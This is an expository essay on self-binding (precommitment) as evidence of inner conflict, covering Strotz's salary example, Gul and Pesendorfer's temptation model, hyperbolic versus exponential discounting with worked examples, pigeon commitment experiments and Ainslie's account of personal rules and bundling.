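# Self-binding as evidence of conflict within an agent

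## What is self-binding, and what could it reveal about an agent?

Self-binding, or precommitment, means acting now to remove an option one would otherwise have later, or to make that option less attractive. People do it when they cut up a credit card or take only a fixed amount of cash to a party. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied it since the 1950s, partly because it is useful and partly because it looks like a sign of inner conflict. People who bind themselves seem to distrust their own later choices, which could mean that they are in some sense divided, though there are other possible explanations.

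The standard example of self-binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey* (translated by Samuel Butler, 1900). Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. Circe has told him that he may listen as long as nobody else does. He plugs his men's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to bind him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he longs to hear more and frowns at the men to signal that they should free him. Two of them tie him more tightly, and the ship gets past.

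A more ordinary example comes from Robert Strotz's economics paper *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz could draw his annual salary over nine months or twelve, and he chose twelve, although he remarked that he could have used the interest. Someone paid over nine months can put a quarter of the money in the bank, earn some interest on it, and live on it for the other three months. Strotz gave up that interest in exchange for a salary he could not spend early.

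### The basic terms

A commitment device is a means of self-binding, such as the rope, the payroll option or a savings account with a penalty for withdrawals. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a survey of the economic research, places these devices on a scale from hard to soft. A hard device imposes a real penalty, such as interest forfeited after a missed instalment, and at the far end of the scale the penalty is so high that the option is gone. A soft device imposes a psychological penalty, such as the discomfort of raiding a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation".

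Bryan and colleagues' definition is narrower. They count an arrangement as a commitment device only if the person makes it mainly to keep to a plan that they might otherwise break, and with no strategic purpose towards others. A season ticket to the opera may qualify if the buyer wants to become more cultured, but not if she wants to keep her husband from a football game. This definition suits a survey of self-control, but it is awkward for anyone asking what self-binding reveals, because applying it requires already knowing the person's motive. The wider sense, which covers any means of self-binding whatever the reason, leaves the motive open.

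A menu is the set of options from which an agent will choose later. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives the example of a person who picks a restaurant in the morning, when she is not yet hungry, and picks a dish from its menu at noon. One restaurant serves a vegetarian dish and a hamburger, and the other serves only the vegetarian dish. In this setting, self-binding is a preference for the smaller menu.

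A preference reversal is a change in how someone ranks two options as time passes, without new information about them. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin compare seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 with eight hours on April 15. They write that on February 1 virtually everyone would prefer the seven hours, but when April 1 comes, most people are apt to put the work off and accept the extra hour. Someone who postpones because of a fever that morning is responding to new information, so this is not a preference reversal.

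An agent is time-inconsistent if it can predictably want to abandon its earlier plan even though it has learned nothing new. Procrastination is a familiar example. Shefrin (2025) adds the case of plans about risk, where people decide today which gambles they would accept tomorrow, then change their minds as events play out.

A sophisticated agent foresees its own preference reversals, while a naive one does not. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that only the sophisticated agent would want fewer options, since the naive one doesn't expect its preferences to change. They suspect that most people are a bit of both. Bryan and colleagues cite a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions for 2007, in which 52% were confident of success but only 12% followed through, so at least 40% were confident and failed.

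### Why giving up an option needs explaining

In the standard economic model, a menu is worth as much as the best option on it. If u(x) is the value of option x, the value of menu A is the maximum of u(x) over all x in A. Removing an option can therefore never raise the menu's value. It lowers the value if that option was the only best one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. An agent of this kind would not pay to lose an option, and would get nothing in return for Strotz's forgone interest.

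Bryan and colleagues make the same point with a runner, Rachel, who can either run or walk a ten-mile training session. Before leaving, she signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. If her preferences are fixed, signing cannot make her better off. The contract changes nothing if she is going to want to run, and if she is going to want to walk, she will either lose $1,000 or complete a run she would rather have skipped. With even a little uncertainty, such as the chance of twisting an ankle at mile four, she would refuse to sign.

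The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are fixed and that the agent has nothing to fear from having the option later. Any explanation of self-binding has to drop at least one of these assumptions.

Strotz thought the rarity of self-binding needed more explaining than its existence. His explanation was that people do not know what they will want or what opportunities will turn up, so they also want to keep their options open. He also described a way of coping without self-binding, called consistent planning, in which the agent rejects every plan it would later abandon and picks the best of the rest. So an agent can be in conflict with itself and never bind itself. A naive agent sees no need to, and a sophisticated one may decide that the device's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, or plan around its own lapses.

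### Three explanations

The first possibility is that the agent has only one way of evaluating its options at any given moment, but its rankings change as rewards get closer. In September, Strotz would rather have some of his salary in July than in April, but by April he would rather spend it right away. If he foresees this change, he can choose the twelve-month schedule in September so that the money is still there in July. Strotz himself gave this explanation, which depends on how quickly a reward loses present value as its delay grows.

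Another possibility is that several drives are active at once, a drive being an internal source of motivation with its own ranking of outcomes. A full bank account would then tempt Strotz all year. Even if he never touched it, leaving it alone would take effort, and a smaller balance would come as a relief. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner is a similar case. She ranks the vegetarian-only menu above the menu with both dishes because the hamburger bothers her merely by being available. She still ranks the menu with both dishes above the hamburger alone, because she would resist the hamburger and order the vegetarian dish. In the model, her preferences do not change between morning and noon. Gul and Pesendorfer write of a "commitment ranking" and a "temptation ranking", and treating these as two drives is an interpretation, though a natural one.

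An agent with one consistent goal may also bind itself for an outside reason. If Strotz had a brother who asked for a loan whenever there was money in the account, the twelve-month salary would protect his savings from the brother rather than from his own impatience. Such cases are common. Bryan and colleagues report strong evidence from developing countries that people want commitment devices because of bargaining with spouses, relatives and neighbours. They also mention the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which is meant to deter an attack by committing its owners to a retaliation they do not want.

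There are other explanations besides these three. Rachel before the run and Rachel during it might disagree about a fact, such as how much running hurts, because pain fades from memory. Bryan and colleagues list further models in which preferences depend on past decisions, or in which removing an option lets a person believe something more convenient. But the three cover most of the debate, and they cast doubt on O'Donoghue and Rabin's strong claim that commitment devices are "smoking guns" that no time-consistent preferences can explain. The claim holds for agents who value a menu by its best item and have nobody else to worry about. But Gul and Pesendorfer's diner is time-consistent and still wants commitment, and the same would be true of a man whose brother borrows from him.

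"Conflict" can mean two things. Conflict across time is disagreement between an agent's earlier and later preferences. Strotz wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to a family of brothers who control an estate one after another. Such an agent has no conflict at any single moment, because in April he just wants to spend. Conflict at one time is disagreement between drives active together, as when the diner orders the vegetarian dish while craving the hamburger. A single evaluator whose preferences reverse has the first kind, an agent with simultaneous drives has the second, and an agent that binds itself only for an outside reason need have neither. Odysseus could be an example of any of these, since the ropes are equally useful in every case. At the mast he may want nothing except to be free, or part of him may still want to sail on. One could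 also treat the song as an outside force, like a drug, that would take over his conduct while his aim of getting home stayed the same.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a person as a population of competing interests, which he derives from hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting is steep at short delays and shallow at long ones, so preferences can reverse as a reward comes near. In *Picoeconomics*, he describes the discount curve as bent into "a shape that generates persistent motivational conflicts". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, on his later book *Breakdown of Will*, calls the competing parties "temporally distinct populations". Ainslie's conflict thus starts out as conflict across time, and popular accounts are misleading when, as they often do, they set his view against hyperbolic discounting. He disagrees more with theories that place two faculties side by side, a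 tradition that Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, traces back to Plato's chariot, with its well-behaved horse and its unruly one.

### What would count as evidence

Behaviour supports one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Philosophers call this the law of likelihood or, more loosely, the likelihood principle. Even an explanation that fits the behaviour perfectly is not supported over a rival that fits it equally well.

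Suppose that half of all people who foresee their own preference reversals would choose the twelve-month salary, as would half of those worn down by constant temptation, but only one in a hundred people with neither trouble. The choice is then fifty times as probable under either kind of conflict as it is without one, so it is strong evidence of conflict. But it is equally probable under both kinds, so it can't distinguish between them, however many people we observe. Now suppose there are also consistent people whose brothers borrow their money, and that half of them choose twelve months too. The choice no longer favours inner conflict over a consistent agent with an outside reason. The most likely explanation also depends on how common each kind of person is. If borrowing brothers are common and preference reversals are rare, a brother is a more likely explanation than a preference reversal.

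Real cases can be just as ambiguous. Ainslie cites the economist Alfred Marshall, who noticed that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts when a larger stock would have been cheaper per unit. Ainslie reads this as an early observation of people paying to forestall their own impulses, which may be right, at least for the alcohol. But a household that can't afford the larger stock will also buy small amounts at the higher price, so Marshall's observation is about as probable under that explanation. Knowing whether the same households still bought small amounts in a week when they had the cash would be more informative.

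Bryan and colleagues conclude that identifying a commitment device requires looking at motives as well as choices. For example, someone may buy in bulk to save trips to the shop or to lock in a plan, as with a long gym membership. Refusing to buy in bulk can also be a commitment, as when someone buys one candy bar instead of a box. They acknowledge that considering motives is awkward for a discipline based on observable choices. The problem is worse with animals such as pigeons, which cannot explain their motives.

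The alternative to asking is to find a choice for which the explanations make different predictions. Suppose a diner knows she would order the vegetarian dish at either restaurant. If she only has to guard against preference reversal, the smaller menu has no benefit for her, and she should not pay extra for it. If she has simultaneous drives, she might well pay extra to avoid the effort of resisting temptation.

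## How can a single evaluator come to bind itself?

Whether a single evaluator's preferences reverse as rewards get closer depends on its discount function, the rule by which a reward loses present value as its delay grows.

### Three discount functions

An exponential discounter reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each unit of delay. If A is the size of the reward and D is its delay, the present value is V = A × δ^D, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9 per day, the reward loses a tenth of its remaining value with each extra day, whether the wait is one day or a hundred.

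A hyperbolic discounter values a reward of size A, delayed by time D, at V = A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. With k = 1 per day, the first day of delay removes half the value, the second removes a third of what is left, and the hundredth removes about 1% of what is left by then.

The two functions can agree at one delay and differ widely at another. Mazur's textbook chapter *Choice* describes a student who is indifferent between $650 today and $1,000 in a year. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.65 per year would also be indifferent, as would a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.54. But in place of $1,000 in five years, the exponential discounter would accept about $116 today, while the hyperbolic one would require about $271. Asking about several delays therefore distinguishes the curves. Ainslie's *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) reviews thirty years of such experiments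 on people and animals and reports that the hyperbola fits better. However, an average of many exponential curves with different rates can have much the same shape, so a good fit does not prove that a single evaluator produced it.

Economists often use a simpler function with a similar effect. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took it from Phelps and Pollak's 1968 model of how much one generation cares about the next and applied it to one person over time. A reward available now keeps its full value, and rewards one, two and three periods away are multiplied by βδ, βδ² and βδ³. If β is less than 1, it reduces every delayed reward by the same proportion, in addition to the exponential discounting by δ. Laibson called the function quasi-hyperbolic, and it is also known as the beta-delta model.

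### A choice between 10 units and 30

Suppose an agent can have 10 units of a reward on day 10 or 30 units on day 13, and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the larger one is worth 30/14, or 2.14. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth its full 10, while the larger one is still three days away and worth 30/4, or 7.5. The agent now prefers the smaller reward, although it has learned nothing new.

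| Day | Value of 10 units on day 10 | Value of 30 units on day 13 | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 2.14 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 4.29 | 1.79 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 9.5 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 7.50 | −2.50 |

Let d be the number of days left until the smaller reward. The two values are equal when 10/(1 + d) = 30/(4 + d), which gives d = 0.5, so the preference flips half a day before the smaller reward arrives. For any rewards S and L, with the larger one coming g days after the smaller, the flip comes gS/(L − S) − 1/k days before the smaller reward. If that number is negative, there is no flip, so hyperbolic discounting does not produce a reversal for every pair of rewards. With k = 0.5, for instance, the larger reward is worth 12 on day 10, when the smaller is worth 10, and the agent waits for the larger one without binding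 itself.

The flip cannot happen for an exponential discounter. On day t, the larger reward is worth 30 × δ^(13 − t) and the smaller one 10 × δ^(10 − t). Dividing the first by the second gives 3δ³, which does not depend on t. If δ is above about 0.69, the agent prefers the larger reward on every day up to day 10, and if δ is lower, it prefers the smaller one on every day. Even an extremely impatient exponential discounter will therefore never disagree with its earlier self about these two rewards.

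This proof assumes that the agent discounts both rewards at the same rate. Ainslie concedes that someone who discounted sobriety more slowly than intoxication could have reversals with exponential curves alone. He answers that reversals occurred in the experiments when both rewards were of the same kind, such as two amounts of grain.

In the beta-delta model, the preference reverses at a slightly different time. With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.99 per day, the agent prefers the larger reward by almost three to one through day 9. On day 10, β no longer reduces the value of the smaller reward, and the agent values it at 10 against 8.7 for the larger one. The temptation therefore arises only when the smaller reward is immediately available, whereas the hyperbolic agent is already tempted half a day before. This is why, in Laibson's model, an asset that takes one period to sell can serve as a commitment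 device. The cash arrives only after the moment in which the owner wanted to spend it has passed.

### Strotz's argument

Strotz proved in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never gives an agent a reason to change its plan merely because time has passed. His agent has a fixed stock of consumption to spread over time. Today, the best plan is the one in which a little extra consumption would bring the same discounted benefit at every date, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving some consumption between dates. Tomorrow the agent repeats the calculation with every future date one day closer. The old plan is still the best one only if this shift multiplies the discount weights of all the remaining dates by the same number. Only an exponential function does that for every shift.

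In Strotz's example, an exponential discounter deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 gives the two years the same relative importance as it will in 1957, so it will then confirm its decision. For plans to change, the weight must depend on distance from the present rather than on the calendar date. Strotz might care more about champagne on September 26 because that is his birthday, but he would have the same preference in March as in August, so it would not upset any plans.

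An agent that foresees that it will change its plan has a reason to bind itself to the current one, whether or not that plan is prudent. Strotz regarded buying on credit as precommitment too, since it often secures a present pleasure by obliging the buyer to pay later.

Strotz supposed that most people are born with discount functions that overvalue the near future, but he had no measurements. He pointed to familiar habits, such as resolving to save more "starting next" month, and to the US Army's custom of giving volunteers a furlough from the day they enlisted. The furlough appealed to people who wanted the security of army life, but not just yet. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, identified the curve that Strotz had drawn, which falls quickly at short delays and slowly at long ones, and by then he had data from pigeons to support it.

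Strotz also thought that upbringing hides the problem. Some people's tastes change until they actually discount at a constant rate, so they have no use for commitment devices. Others only learn to behave as if they did, and occasionally binge. The two groups may look alike most of the time, but Strotz expected the second to use a commitment device whenever a practical one was available. An agent's steady behaviour is therefore poor evidence that it has no conflict across time.

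### What the single-evaluator account predicts

The account predicts that the agent choosing between 10 units and 30 will be willing to bind itself until day 9.5 and not afterwards. If it pays when it binds itself, it should pay no more than the advantage of waiting, which rises from 1.23 on day 0 to a peak of about 1.79 around three days before the smaller reward, then falls to zero. On day 10 it should be willing to pay up to 2.5 to be released. Strotz expected people to regret their commitments, at least for a while, because a commitment that nobody ever wanted to escape would have had no purpose.

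The device therefore has to bind an agent that has changed its mind. Laibson points out that a contract obliging people to save would tend to fail, because their future selves would want to renegotiate it and American courts generally refuse to enforce the penalties in such contracts. An asset that is slow or costly to sell doesn't depend on anyone enforcing a promise.

The agent must also expect to give in, or have learned from experience that it does. A naive agent should therefore give up nothing for the device, and one that puts the chance of giving in at 10% should give up at most a tenth of 1.23 on day 0, or about 0.12. Laibson notes that the economist George Akerlof had analysed a special case of the same preferences, assuming that consumers do not foresee their reversals. So we cannot tell from the discount function alone whether an agent will bind itself or keep putting things off.

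Finally, the agent should care whether the device works. It has no reason to take an action that has a downside and leaves the tempting option in place. Experimenters can therefore check, as a control, whether an animal still pecks a key when pecking doesn't remove the tempting option, because it might peck for reasons unrelated to what the key prevents.

A failed prediction would count against the account, but a successful one supports it less than Laibson assumed. He wrote that only agents with dynamically inconsistent preferences would choose commitment, but four years later Gul and Pesendorfer described a diner with consistent preferences who chooses it. Laibson also observed that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets held by American households at the end of 1994 was illiquid, meaning hard to turn into cash quickly. We would expect this if people were using such assets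 to restrain themselves, but people also buy houses to live in, and pension plans often come with tax advantages, as Laibson acknowledged.

### Do animals reverse their preferences?

Animals are useful here because they aren't trying to follow a theory of rational choice or please the experimenter. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. Pecking the green key gave two seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds, and pecking the white key gave four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so taking the smaller reward did not bring the next trial sooner. They varied D between 0.01 and 12 seconds in 320 sessions over eleven months.

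When the delay before the smaller reward (D) was almost zero, all six birds preferred that reward. All six switched to the larger reward as D increased, at some point below 8 seconds. When the experimenters shortened D again, four birds returned to the smaller reward, but two kept choosing the larger one every time. The discount function alone does not predict those two birds' behavior. They may have learned something in the long-delay sessions or formed a habit.

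The hyperbolic formula fits these numbers reasonably well. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* cites an estimate, from another experiment, that food loses 75% of its value for pigeons in the first second of delay. This gives k = 3 per second, and the formula then predicts a flip about 3.7 seconds before the smaller reward, within the range that Ainslie and Herrnstein found.

The formula does worse with a 1981 experiment by Green and colleagues, which Mazur describes. Their pigeons could have two seconds of grain after a 2-second delay or six seconds of grain after a 6-second delay, and they chose the smaller reward on nearly every trial. When the experimenters added 18 seconds to both delays, the birds chose the larger reward more than 80% of the time. Preference shifted in the direction the formula predicts, but if value is proportional to feeding time, the formula favours the larger reward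 in both conditions, whatever the value of k. The formula could fit both results if six seconds of grain is worth less than three times as much as two seconds. For example, if it is worth two and a half times as much and k = 3, preference would reverse when the smaller reward is 2.3 seconds away.

Choices also appear to depend on more than the amount and delay of the rewards. Mazur reports that pigeons in an experiment by Grosch and Neuringer waited 15 seconds for a preferred grain on about 80% of trials. When the food was visible behind a transparent barrier, they waited on only about 15%. The rewards and delays were unchanged, so a discount function that depends only on amount and delay cannot explain the difference.

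### Pigeons that bind themselves

A bird that reverses its preference has not yet bound itself. In the experiments above, the experimenters, not the bird, made the early choice final. Zentall (2017) describes this technique as forcing the animal to commit itself earlier, and it does make animals less impulsive. A test of self-binding has to let the bird choose whether to keep the tempting option available.

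In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) gave pigeons an initial choice that determined which options they would have later. Pecking one key led, after T seconds, to a choice between two seconds of grain immediately and four seconds of grain after a 4-second delay. Pecking the other key led, after the same wait, to only the larger, delayed reward. When both rewards were available, the pigeons invariably took the immediate grain.

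When T was short, the birds chose the key that kept both options open and then took the smaller reward, but when T was long, they chose the key that left only the larger one. Hyperbolic discounting easily explains this switch. It would be hard to explain if pigeons valued a menu as much as its best item, because the larger reward was available either way. The amounts and delays are those Ainslie and Herrnstein used later, and with k = 3 the bird should begin to bind itself once T exceeds about 3.7 seconds.

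Ainslie published a different version in 1974, with ten pigeons. Pecking a key brought a small amount of food at once, while leaving it alone brought a larger amount later. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it prevented the tempting key from appearing. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked the earlier key and then had to wait for the larger reward.

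Ainslie also ran the control, in which the early key no longer prevented the temptation, and the birds stopped pecking it. Pigeons tend to peck at lit keys that come before food, so without the control, that tendency might have explained the early pecks. The control showed that the three birds' behaviour depended on what the key did, as the account predicts.

The other seven pigeons may have discounted so steeply that their preference had already flipped when the early key lit up, so they had no reason to peck it. Or the flip may have come later and they never learned what the key did, which would make them similar to naive agents. The share of birds that bound themselves cannot distinguish these possibilities. Varying when the early key appears would help, since a bird whose preference had already flipped should start to bind itself if the key lit up early enough.

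In a study by Deluty and colleagues, reported by Mazur, rats tended to choose a large, delayed shock over a smaller, more immediate one. But if they could commit themselves to the smaller shock a few seconds before the trial, they often did. The hyperbolic formula also predicts this. If the 10 and 30 units in the example are pains instead of rewards, the agent prefers the smaller, earlier pain on day 0 but switches to the larger, later one on day 10.

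*Commitment using punishment* (1996) describes pigeons that could commit to the larger reward by choosing in advance to be punished if they took the smaller one. Unlike Rachlin and Green's birds, they could still take the smaller reward and be punished, and occasionally they did. An agent that predicted its later choices perfectly would never accept a penalty too small to deter it, so these birds were either making mistakes or relying on a rule that worked most of the time.

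### Foresight or reinforcement?

The experiments can be explained without assuming that a pigeon that binds itself knows its own weakness. In Rachlin and Green's experiment, a bird that always takes the smaller, earlier reward when offered both learns that one key leads to two seconds of grain after T seconds and the other to four seconds of grain after T + 4 seconds. It can choose between the keys from these results alone, without foreseeing that it will face a second choice or what it will want then. With k = 3 and T = 10, the key that keeps both options open is worth 2/31, or 0.065, and the key that binds is worth 4/43, or 0.093. If the bird's tendency to peck each key grows in proportion to the discounted value of the food that follows, it will come to prefer the binding key.

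The same reasoning applies to Ainslie's three birds. Pecking the early key led to more food than not pecking it, and that far in advance, the extra food outweighed the extra delay. Ainslie described the early peck as a learnable device, which is a more modest claim than saying the birds had foresight.

Even the discounting may reflect an attitude to the future less than it appears to. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* reports that animals in these tasks respond almost entirely to the delay before a reward and hardly at all to the delay after it. Suppose an animal maximised food per second up to the moment of eating, with a fixed time c added for each attempt. It would value a reward of size A after a delay D at A/(c + D), which ranks rewards in the same order as A/(1 + kD) with k = 1/c. Ainslie likewise notes that the standard formula for how foraging animals choose their prey is hyperbolic.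 A simple foraging rule could thus produce both the impulsive choice and the binding when the experimenter fixes the length of each trial.

Foresight and reinforcement would lead to different behavior when the rewards change. Suppose a pigeon has learned that pecking a certain key removes the smaller reward, and the experimenter then increases that reward so much that waiting is no longer worthwhile, even when both rewards are far off. A bird that looked ahead could stop binding itself as soon as it knew about the change, while a bird that relied only on the past results of pecking the key would keep pecking it until enough new trials had changed the key's relative value.

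## What does Ainslie mean by competing interests?

For George Ainslie, an interest is the set of things someone has learned to do to get a particular kind of reward. On his website, Picoeconomics, he calls a person's interests "learned processes". An interest is dominant while its reward has the highest discounted value, and at other times a different interest takes over. Ainslie (2017) defines reward as whatever makes the behaviours that precede it more likely to recur, so an interest is a product of reinforcement and does not need a mind of its own. His account of people starts from the same kind of learning seen in pigeons, which can learn to peck a key that removes a temptation simply because pecking it leads to more food.

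In his journals, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, the novelist John Cheever describes waking at three in the morning with "the feelings of a temperance worker" and reaching for the whiskey bottle at noon. In Ainslie's terms, Cheever had an interest in whiskey and another in, say, a productive evening. Ainslie calls the study of how such interests compete "picoeconomics" and thinks of it as economics on a scale smaller than the individual.

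### From the matching law to interests

The hyperbolic curve came from experiments on choice, not from a theory of divided selves. In 1961, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that subjects with two continuing sources of reward divide their choices in proportion to how frequent, large and immediate the rewards are, a pattern known as the matching law. Ainslie applied it to single choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. If a reward's value (V) is proportional to its amount (A) and its immediacy, then V = A/D, where D is the delay, so doubling the delay halves the value. This can't be right at zero delay, where the value would be infinite. Mazur's formula, V = A/(1 + kD), where k sets how steeply value falls with delay, avoids this problem and behaves in much the same way at long delays.

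The shape of the discount curve affects which behaviors are reinforced. If Cheever had discounted exponentially and preferred the productive evening, he would have had no occasion to learn ways of getting whiskey instead. With a hyperbolic curve, he prefers each reward for part of the day and keeps learning how to get both, which is how incompatible interests survive in the same person.

Each interest also comes to include ways of dealing with the other. If locking up the whiskey in the morning helps Cheever get a good evening's work done, he will be more likely to lock it up again. If he finds the key at noon and gets a drink, he will be more likely to look for it again. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso compare this to interest groups competing in a body politic. The comparison is loose, since Cheever has only learned different things at different times of day.

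Ainslie calls the relationship between a person's successive motivational states "limited warfare" because the states share some goals. At noon, Cheever wants a drink now, but he would still rather be sober next week, as he would have at three in the morning. This shared preference makes a compromise possible.

### Four ways to forestall a rival

*Breakdown of Will* describes four kinds of tactic people learn to protect a current preference against a later one. The most obvious is an external device, which is self-binding in the ordinary sense. Ainslie and Monterosso's examples range from gastric bypass surgery to buying only healthy food, so that a late-night binge would require a trip to the shop. Someone can also tell his friends that he will never eat meat again, so that he will lose face if he does. But people find ways around such devices. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*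 gives the example of a man who has told everyone he is quitting cigarettes and starts taking long solitary drives in the country to smoke.

People can also control their attention. In Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments, children who intended to wait for a better treat tried not to look at the one in front of them or think about how good it would be. In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) calls this suppression and compares it to a chairman who holds the floor and avoids recognising the opposition. Suppression is hard to keep up for long, and it works equally well for giving in to temptation, since a drinker can avoid thinking about the hangover.

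A third tactic is to prepare one's emotions, for example by leaving an argument before getting angry. Ainslie and Monterosso include some of Freud's defence mechanisms here, such as isolation, in which a person keeps an idea but detaches the feeling from it. People who use this tactic also have to give up the pleasure of entertaining an appetite they don't mean to act on.

These tactics work by changing the situation in advance or keeping the temptation out of mind. Ainslie wanted to explain how someone can look at a drink, know exactly how good it would be, and still refuse it. His explanation is the fourth tactic, personal rules, such as "no drinking before nine in the evening". Such a rule leaves the whiskey on the table, but it can give the person more to lose by drinking it, because more than one evening is then at stake.

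### Why a series is easier to resist than a single temptation

Ainslie's argument for personal rules depends on the long tail of the hyperbolic curve. Ainslie imagines four rewards of 10 units each, arriving 10 time units apart, and works out their total value 10 time units before the first one arrives. He chooses the discount rates so that the first reward is worth 1.0 under both functions. For the exponential discounter, δ is 0.794 and each further reward is worth a tenth of the one before:

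1.0 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 1.111

For the hyperbolic discounter, k is 0.9, and the values are 10/(1 + 9), 10/(1 + 18), 10/(1 + 27) and 10/(1 + 36):

1.0 + 0.526 + 0.357 + 0.270 = 2.15

With ten rewards, the exponential total is still 1.11, while the hyperbolic total has risen to 3.08. Distant rewards therefore add much more to a hyperbolic discounter's total.

But higher totals alone do not make anyone more patient, because the totals for the tempting rewards go up too. Consider again the agent with k = 1 per day who can have 10 units on day 10 or 30 units on day 13. Suppose the same choice recurs every ten days, and on day 10 the agent must make one decision for the whole series.

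| Choices in the series | Smaller reward every time | Larger reward every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 10.91 | 9.64 |
| 3 | 11.39 | 10.89 |
| 4 | 11.71 | 11.78 |

The agent would take the smaller reward if it were deciding about one, two or three occasions together, but with four it prefers to wait every time. Only the first of the smaller rewards is immediate, and when the others are still far away the agent values them less than the larger ones. Deciding about several occasions together is called bundling. It makes no difference to an exponential discounter, for whom the larger reward is worth 3δ³ times the smaller one in every pair, and so also in the total.

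Ainslie thinks bundling is evidence for the true hyperbola over the beta-delta function that economists prefer. He writes that beta-delta predicts bundling so weakly that it almost contradicts it. That is true at the steep rate he chose, at which a reward loses nine-tenths of its value every 10 time units, but not in general. The earlier beta-delta agent, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.99 per day, takes the smaller reward when it faces the choice once, but would wait if it were deciding for just two occasions together, because waiting is then worth 16.6 against 12.7. Ainslie concedes that beta-delta can produce bundling when δ is high. He objects that people are not born with such low discount rates, so a theory that starts from them doesn't explain how people become patient. That is a reasonable objection to the theory's starting point, but given his concession, we could not tell from bundling in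 adults which of the two functions they have.

### Personal rules as a prisoner's dilemma

On day 10, the agent in the table has an even better option than waiting every time: taking the smaller reward today and the larger one on the next three occasions. That plan is worth 14.28, against 11.78 for always waiting. Ten days later, the same reasoning will favour another exception. For Cheever, this would mean drinking at noon today and starting his sober life tomorrow. So besides knowing that a whole series would be better, he needs a reason not to make an exception "just this once".

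Ainslie finds the reason in a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, they may cooperate for fear of retaliation. Cheever today and Cheever tomorrow are in a similar position. Each day, he would most like to drink now and abstain from then on, but if he acts on that preference every day, he will never be sober.

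If Cheever drinks today, he will have less reason to believe he will stay sober. At noon tomorrow, abstaining will look like wasted effort, since he will probably drink the day after anyway. He may therefore refuse the drink today to protect his expectation of future sobriety, even though tomorrow's Cheever can't retaliate against today's and would have no motive to. Ainslie calls this intertemporal bargaining. It depends on self-prediction, because people who are unsure what they will do later treat what they do now as evidence.

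How much this evidence has to matter depends on how many occasions are left. In the example, giving in on day 10 gains the agent 2.5 units of present value, and waiting on the next three occasions is worth 2.57 units more than giving in on all of them. If only those three occasions are left, the agent should wait today only if a lapse would reduce its chance of waiting on each of them by at least 97 percentage points. If nine are left, waiting on all of them is worth 4.38 units more, and a reduction of 57 points is enough. An agent can therefore keep to a rule that covers a long series even if it believes that it might still wait on later occasions after one lapse.

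If the reduction is zero, the agent should always give in. The same reasoning applies in John Monterosso's thought experiment, in which an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing today's cigarette would then be pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, she has little reason to refuse, because one cigarette would be harmless. Abstaining now is worthwhile only if her future smoking is in doubt. Ainslie concludes that today's choice matters to her as a precedent.

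The account also explains why a single lapse can be so damaging. Psychologists have found that people who give in after a period of abstinence often lose confidence abruptly and then lose control, which they call the abstinence violation effect. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, cites evidence that the drug itself may not be the cause. In one experiment, alcoholics drank either alcoholic punch or a placebo that tasted the same. Believing they had drunk alcohol led to craving, but the alcohol itself did not. This result fits self-prediction well, although drinkers might also have learned to associate the belief with the pleasure of drinking.

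Personal rules are vulnerable to excuses. An alcoholic may reason that drinking on New Year's Eve would not threaten her sobriety for the rest of the year, but she could reason the same way about birthdays or Saturdays. Ainslie therefore expects rules to work best where there is a clear line that is hard to redraw, such as between some drinking and none. He reports that most smokers eventually quit for good, as do about half of alcoholics, while only 5% of overweight dieters lose weight in the long term. Everyone has to eat something, so no particular diet stands out as the one to stick to. But weight loss also makes people hungrier, which could explain the dieters' failures without any bargaining.

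### The bundling experiments

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on undergraduates in 2001. They used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum each student would take over a larger, delayed one. They then offered five such choices, one week apart. Some students chose afresh each week, while others made one choice in the first week that settled all five. Those who chose for the whole series were much more likely to take the larger, later sums, as Ainslie's theory predicts. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with slices of pizza.

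They also tested self-prediction by telling another group, who chose separately each week, that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. These students were more patient than those who chose weekly without being told this, but less patient than those who had to choose for all five weeks at once. This result is the most direct support for personal rules in these experiments. However, the students may have taken the remark as a hint about what the experimenters wanted, or as advice to be sensible.

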